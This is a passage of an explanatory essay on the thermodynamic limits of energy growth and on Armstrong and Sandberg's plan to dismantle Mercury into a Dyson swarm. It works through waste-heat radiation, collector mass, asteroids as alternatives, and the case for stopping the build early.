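where *P* is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. The result is about 22,000 times the world's present energy use of 633 exajoules a year, or 20 terawatts. If energy use grows at a steady rate *r*, it reaches that level after ln(22,000)/*r* years, which is 10/*r*:

| Yearly growth in non-solar energy | Years until the surface reaches 373 K |
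|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 3% | 333 |
| 15% | 67 |

The 15% is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, but the 67-year estimate applies that rate to the world's whole energy supply, starting now. AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, by Nachtrieb and Smith's count. If AI's electricity use alone grew by 15% a year, it would take about 107 years to reach the limit.

The formula also starts from about 255 kelvin, the Earth's temperature as seen from space. The surface is warmer, about 288 kelvin on average, because greenhouse gases hold back some of its heat. Starting from 288 kelvin shortens the 1,000 years to about 930. The choice of temperature limit matters much more. Warming the surface by three degrees, which would already do great harm, takes only about 250 times today's energy use. Growth of 3% a year would reach that in about 184 years. The actual time would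 be shorter, because a warmer atmosphere holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

Nachtrieb and Smith's date depends only on the logarithm of the limit, so it changes little with the limit but a lot with the growth rate. Energy use grows 22,000-fold in between 14 and 15 doublings, so an economy that ran on fusion and doubled its energy use every year would reach the boiling point in less than 15 years. If fusion plants could somehow multiply as fast as Binder's panels, it would take less than eight months. Better technology can get more useful work from the same amount of energy, but all of that energy still becomes heat.

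Unlike a fusion plant, a solar panel uses energy that was already reaching the planet. It takes sunlight that would have warmed the ground and sends part of it elsewhere as electricity, which becomes heat where people use it. Panels warm the planet as a whole only if they make it absorb more sunlight than before, which depends on where they are placed. Suppose panels that reflect 10% of the light cover desert sand that reflected 35%. At 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, the panels and ground together would absorb 50 watts more than the sand did, while delivering 40 watts of electricity. On dark ground, the panels would add hardly any heat. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would release 100 watts of new heat for the same 40 watts.

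Solar power on Earth also has a ceiling. Covering all the land with Binder's panels would supply about 6 petawatts, 300 times the world's present energy use, and leave no room for farms or forests. An industry that started at 18 terawatts and doubled every 16 days would reach that output in about four and a half months. The sunlight reaching Earth totals about 8,600 times present energy use, by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures. Collectors in space could gather far more, but any power they beamed to Earth would warm it just as fusion would.

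## Taking Mercury apart: energy, time and waste heat at planetary scale

The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and almost all the rest escapes into space. Capturing it would take a Dyson swarm, a set of collectors all around the Sun, and only planets and asteroids hold enough material to build one. According to Epoch AI, some people expect such swarms within a few years after AI research is automated.

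### Dyson's proposal

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that astronomers look for civilisations that had surrounded their stars. An industry that grows by 1% a year becomes about a trillion times larger in 3,000 years, and by then it would need most of its star's light. Jupiter has enough material for a layer two to three metres thick around the Sun, at twice the Earth's distance. From outside, the layer would look like a large, dark object at 200 to 300 kelvin, radiating as much energy as the Sun but in the infrared.

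Dyson estimated that taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would require 10³⁷ joules, or 800 years of the Sun's output. His estimate was generous, since overcoming the gravity of a uniform ball of Jupiter's size and mass takes only about a fifth as much. The builders would have very little power at first, because they can't collect the Sun's output until they have built the collectors. Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, calls this a bootstrap problem and thinks construction would probably take much longer than a thousand years. His search of infrared satellite data found only a few doubtful candidates.

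Dyson meant a swarm of separate objects, each on its own orbit. Armagh Planetarium's *Whatever Happened to Dyson Spheres* quotes him as saying that the rigid shell many people imagine is "mechanically impossible". In Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, an interview recorded in 1998, he blamed science fiction writers for the shell and recalled showing that electrical machinery could take a planet apart by spinning it until its equator flew off. In his 1966 version, which would take tens of thousands of years, satellites would apply magnetic fields to metal grids on the planet's surface. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, quotes Dyson's description of his methods as "crude and clumsy", but they only had to show that the job was possible.

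### Thirty-one years to dismantle Mercury

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives a far shorter timetable. It argues that a civilisation could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach, and calculates that launching them would take at most six hours of the Sun's output. To collect that output, it proposes turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm.

Lifting the first kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules. Gravity weakens as the planet shrinks, so the average is only about 5.4 million. For a uniform ball of mass *M* and radius *R*, the total is

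*E* = 3*GM*²/5*R*

where *G* is the gravitational constant. For Mercury this is 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, almost three billion years of the world's present energy use. The Sun emits that much in about 80 minutes.

The builders would start with very little of the Sun's output and use each batch of collectors to power the launch of the next. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

1. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight that reaches them to Mercury as usable power.
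2. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
3. A tenth of the delivered energy lifts material into space. The rest goes into processing it or becomes losses.
4. Turning the material into collectors and placing them in the right orbit takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

If half of Mercury were made into a layer of solar collectors around the Sun at the planet's present distance, each square metre would weigh 3.9 kilograms, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Making each square metre requires lifting 7.8 kilograms of the planet's material, which takes 71 million joules. Sunlight there delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, of which 300 go into lifting material. A square metre of collector can therefore lift the material for another square metre in 2.7 days, or for about 670 in five years.

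The five-year processing time slows growth much more than the energy requirement does. Armstrong and Sandberg find that Mercury would be completely dismantled in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years. A simplified calculation with the same assumptions gives about 35 years, or about ten if processing takes one year instead of five.

A complete swarm would supply the lifting energy in about 40 hours, even with all the losses in the plan. An early press objection, Boyle's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy*, left out this feedback and reported a calculation that the collectors would need 174 years to recover the energy spent. They could take that long only if they gathered less than a millionth of the Sun's output.

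### Are the assumptions reasonable?

The energy allowance looks adequate. If lifting a kilogram takes a tenth of the energy, about 81 million joules remain, slightly more than industry uses today to make a kilogram of aluminium. Five years of processing also looks conservative compared with Binder's solar industry, which could double in weeks.

Getting started would be hard. By Wright's rough estimate, people had put about 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into Earth orbit by 2023, a tenth of what the plan needs on Mercury on the first day. Jack Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, prefers Mars, partly because Mercury is hard to reach. The European and Japanese BepiColombo mission, launched in 2018, was planned to take seven years and nine planetary flybys to get there. Smith also notes that iron makes up only about 1% of Mercury's crust, because most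 of it is in the core. The first collectors would therefore have to be made of other materials, such as aluminium and silicon.

The launch rate is much harder to believe. Removing the planet in four years means lifting an average of 35 kilograms per second from every square metre of its surface, which would lower the ground by more than 20 metres an hour. Armstrong and Sandberg reason that machines can do any job people can do, including building more machines, so scale alone is no obstacle. They explain how the launchers could be built, but not how they would fit on the surface and keep running while the ground beneath them is removed.

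### How fast Mercury can lose heat

The launchers would also get hot. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay in exploratory engineering, points out that near the end of the plan a significant fraction of the Sun's output would be going to Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling Mercury's core, but they don't calculate how the planet's surface would shed the waste heat from the work.

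Mercury has no air or water to carry heat away, so its surface has to radiate the heat. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface of 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate the Sun's whole output. Iron and most rock melt below about 2,000 kelvin and boil at around 3,000. Even tantalum hafnium carbide, one of the most heat-resistant materials known, melts at about 4,000.

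Suppose that a fraction *η* of the energy reaching Mercury's surface goes into lifting material and the rest becomes heat there. The time needed to get rid of the heat is

*t* = (*E*/*σAT*⁴) × (1 − *η*)/*η*

where *A* is Mercury's surface area. The essay assumes that *η* is 50%, so that lifting produces as much heat as lift. Here are the times for that and three other efficiencies:

| Surface temperature | Heat radiated (watts) | Time at 10% efficiency | At 50% | At 90% | At 99% |
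|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 121,000 years | 13,400 years | 1,500 years | 136 years |
| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7,600 years | 840 years | 93 years | 8.5 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 1,500 years | 166 years | 18 years | 1.7 years |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 470 years | 52 years | 5.8 years | 6 months |

These times assume that Mercury keeps its full surface area. If it stays a sphere as it shrinks, it has less surface to radiate from, and all the times in the table increase by two-thirds, for example from 840 years to 1,400.

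The 10% column matches the plan's own figure if all the remaining energy turns into heat on the surface. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because Armstrong and Sandberg picture a factory that would process the material and release its heat in orbit. But the efficiency still has to include every machine on the ground. If a receiver turns 90% of the incoming power into electricity and a launcher turns 90% of that into lift, the combined efficiency is 81%, and the job takes about 200 years at 2,000 kelvin.

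Finishing in four years would require an efficiency of 99.5% at 2,000 kelvin, or 99.97% at 1,000 kelvin. No law of physics rules this out, so better engineering could save a great deal of time. However, machines usually waste more energy when they run faster, and many work worse when hot. According to the essay, the receivers would probably be the hardest part, because they would have to stay solid at these temperatures while converting power efficiently.

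The heat limit would take effect long before the swarm was finished. With Mercury's surface at 2,000 kelvin and 50% efficiency, the digging could use at most about 1.4 × 10²⁰ watts, which a swarm one-millionth complete would supply. The essay estimates that the plan would reach this limit after about two decades. After that, new collectors would no longer speed up the digging, so the exponential growth would stop with most of the planet still there.

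### Does the plan break the second law?

A critic in an online discussion objected, more fundamentally, that nobody can concentrate sunlight on Mercury as strongly as the plan requires. The critic imagined focusing the heat radiation from a large body on a small one until the small one became hotter than the large one. An engine that ran on the temperature difference and returned its waste heat to the large body would then be a perpetual motion machine.

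This is correct for mirrors and lenses, which can make the Sun fill more of Mercury's sky but can't make any patch of that sky brighter than the Sun's surface. At best, the whole sky would look like the Sun, and Mercury would warm to the Sun's surface temperature, about 5,800 kelvin. It would then receive 4.7 × 10²¹ watts, as much power as a patch of the Sun with Mercury's surface area emits.

The Sun is about 285 times as wide as Mercury, but the critic took it to be half a million times as wide and so put the limit at only about 10¹⁵ watts. The plan uses more than 10²⁴ watts near the end. With the correct ratio, mirrors alone would fall short of that by a factor of about 200, not the billion that the critic claimed.

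Armstrong and Sandberg describe large, light mirrors that would focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells in the swarm. These would turn part of the sunlight into work, which lasers or microwaves could then carry to Mercury. Work can heat something to any temperature. For example, the NIF laser could use electricity from solar panels to make its fuel far hotter than the Sun's surface.

The entropy doesn't disappear. Wright calculates the most work that an ideal swarm could send elsewhere:

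*η* = 1 − (*R*☉/*R*)^(2/3)

where *R*☉ is the Sun's radius and *R* is the swarm's distance from its centre. At Mercury's distance this is about 95%. Out of every 100 joules of sunlight, 95 can leave as work with no entropy. The other 5 leave the collectors as heat at about 300 kelvin, and they can carry all the entropy that arrived with the sunlight because cooler radiation carries more entropy per joule. The plan assumes an efficiency of only a third, well within this limit.

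The critic's perpetual motion machine doesn't work with such a swarm. If the 95 joules of work heated Mercury to 97,000 kelvin, an ideal engine running between Mercury and the Sun could recover about 89 of them, so the hot planet would only store the swarm's energy, with some loss.

So the plan doesn't break the second law, but the critic was right that the power would cause a severe heat problem once it arrived. The critic later said that an engine on Mercury would need radiators far larger than the planet to stay cool, which is a sound objection to the 31-year timetable.

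### Putting the heat somewhere else

Storing the waste heat inside the planet, as has been suggested, would warm all of Mercury by about 11,000 degrees. This assumes that lifting the material produces as much heat as useful work, which is 5.4 million joules per kilogram of Mercury, and uses the essay's heat capacity of 500 joules per kilogram per degree. Heat also spreads only about 35 metres through rock in 20 years, so the surface would melt while the interior was still cold.

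The departing material could carry away some of the heat. A kilogram that left molten, 1,500 degrees hotter than it started, would remove a little over a million joules, about a fifth of its share of the heat. Vaporising the planet would remove much more, but would require capturing the vapour.

Larger radiators would help. To finish in four years at 50% efficiency and 1,000 kelvin, the builders would need radiators with about 3,400 times Mercury's surface area, equal to the surface area of a sphere twice as wide as Jupiter. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests using *orbital rings*, fast-moving hoops around a planet that could hold platforms above the ground, to support a network of heat exchangers. The builders would have to make those structures first and pump an enormous flow of coolant through them.

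The essay's most interesting idea is to move part of the launch off the planet. Machines on the ground would throw material only a few hundred metres up, and a heavy, cup-shaped satellite would sweep past and catch it. The collision would turn about half of the energy into heat, but that heat would be in the satellite, which could radiate it far from Mercury. The essay leaves open how large the satellites would have to be to survive these collisions and how soon each could be used again.

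### Using less of the planet

The easiest way to reduce the heat is to lift less. Removing a fraction *α* of Mercury from the outside takes a fraction

1 − (1 − *α*)^(5/3)

of the total energy, which is about 5*α*/3 when *α* is small. The fraction needed depends on the weight of the collectors. These figures are for a complete swarm at Mercury's distance, with half the material usable and an efficiency of 50%:

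| Weight per square metre | Share of Mercury needed | Lifting energy (J) | Time at 1,000 K | Time at 2,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 kg, the original plan | all | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 13,400 years | 840 years |
| 100 g, like Binder's plastic-film panel | 2.6% | 7.6 × 10²⁸ | 570 years | 35 years |
| 8 g, an iron film 0.001 mm thick | 0.2% | 6 × 10²⁷ | 45 years | 2.8 years |
| 1.5 g, a foil that sunlight can hold up | 0.04% | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 9 years | 6 months |

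The foil in the last row is so light that the pressure of sunlight on it balances the Sun's gravity, so it could hover without orbiting. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a film about 0.001 millimetres thick, but supported by a network of struts. The struts, engines and transmitters would add weight, and nobody has shown that such a film could keep its shape for years so close to the Sun. Binder's panel is only a guide to weight, because ordinary plastic would be a poor choice there.

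Still, better design could save the most here. Making the collectors a thousand times lighter cuts the lifting energy about 600-fold with the same launchers. It might also remove the need to use the iron core, because the crust holds about 2% of Mercury's mass and contains plenty of aluminium.

Moving the swarm closer to the Sun would also save material. At a quarter of Mercury's distance, a complete swarm would have a sixteenth of the area. By Wright's formula, the ideal efficiency falls only from 95% to 87%, though the radiators would run at about 760 kelvin instead of 300. Wright concludes that a small, hot swarm generally makes the best use of mass.

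### Asteroids

Small bodies are much easier to take apart without overheating. At the same density, the energy needed to dismantle a body grows with the fifth power of its radius, but its surface area grows only with the square, so the time it takes to radiate the waste heat at a given temperature grows with the cube. Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, is about a fifth as wide as Mercury and less than half as dense. At 1,000 kelvin and 50% efficiency, dismantling it would take about 15 years, compared with 13,400 for Mercury.

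The asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, so it couldn't supply the heavy collectors in the original plan. It has enough material for the 8-gram film if half of its mass is usable. Ceres alone might be enough, though much of it is ice.

Sunlight at Ceres is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury, which would slow early growth. The finished collectors would also have to travel inwards, perhaps as solar sails pushed by sunlight. Builders could start on Mercury and move to the asteroids when Mercury reached its heat limit. They would then have a large supply of power and many separate surfaces to radiate heat from.

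### Stopping short

A complete swarm would also be hard to maintain and coordinate. If each collector covered a square kilometre, there would be about 4 × 10¹⁶ of them. Even if only one in a million failed each year, about 40 billion would fail annually. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that the collectors would need careful coordination to avoid collisions and would sometimes block each other's light, but they expect ample power for course corrections. Carrigan adds that the swarm's own gravity might make it collapse into a disk unless the collectors steered, perhaps with solar sails.

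People have little experience with anything similar. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) describes a 1958 proposal at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to put a ring of 480 million small copper antennas around the Earth for military communications. The project made two experimental launches before communications satellites replaced it. Today's satellite constellations are actively steered swarms, but they contain thousands of objects rather than quadrillions.

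A builder could avoid most of these problems by stopping early. When Mercury reached its heat limit at 2,000 kelvin, the swarm would be only a millionth complete, but it would already supply about seven million times as much energy as the world uses now. Even with the heavy collectors of the original plan, building this much of the swarm would use at most about the top metre and a half of Mercury's surface.

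Matching the world's present energy use would take far less. Smith calculates that perfect collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need to cover 13,500 square kilometres. At the plan's efficiency of one-third, that becomes about 40,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Switzerland. At 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the collectors would weigh about 160 million tonnes, as much as the steel the world makes in a month.
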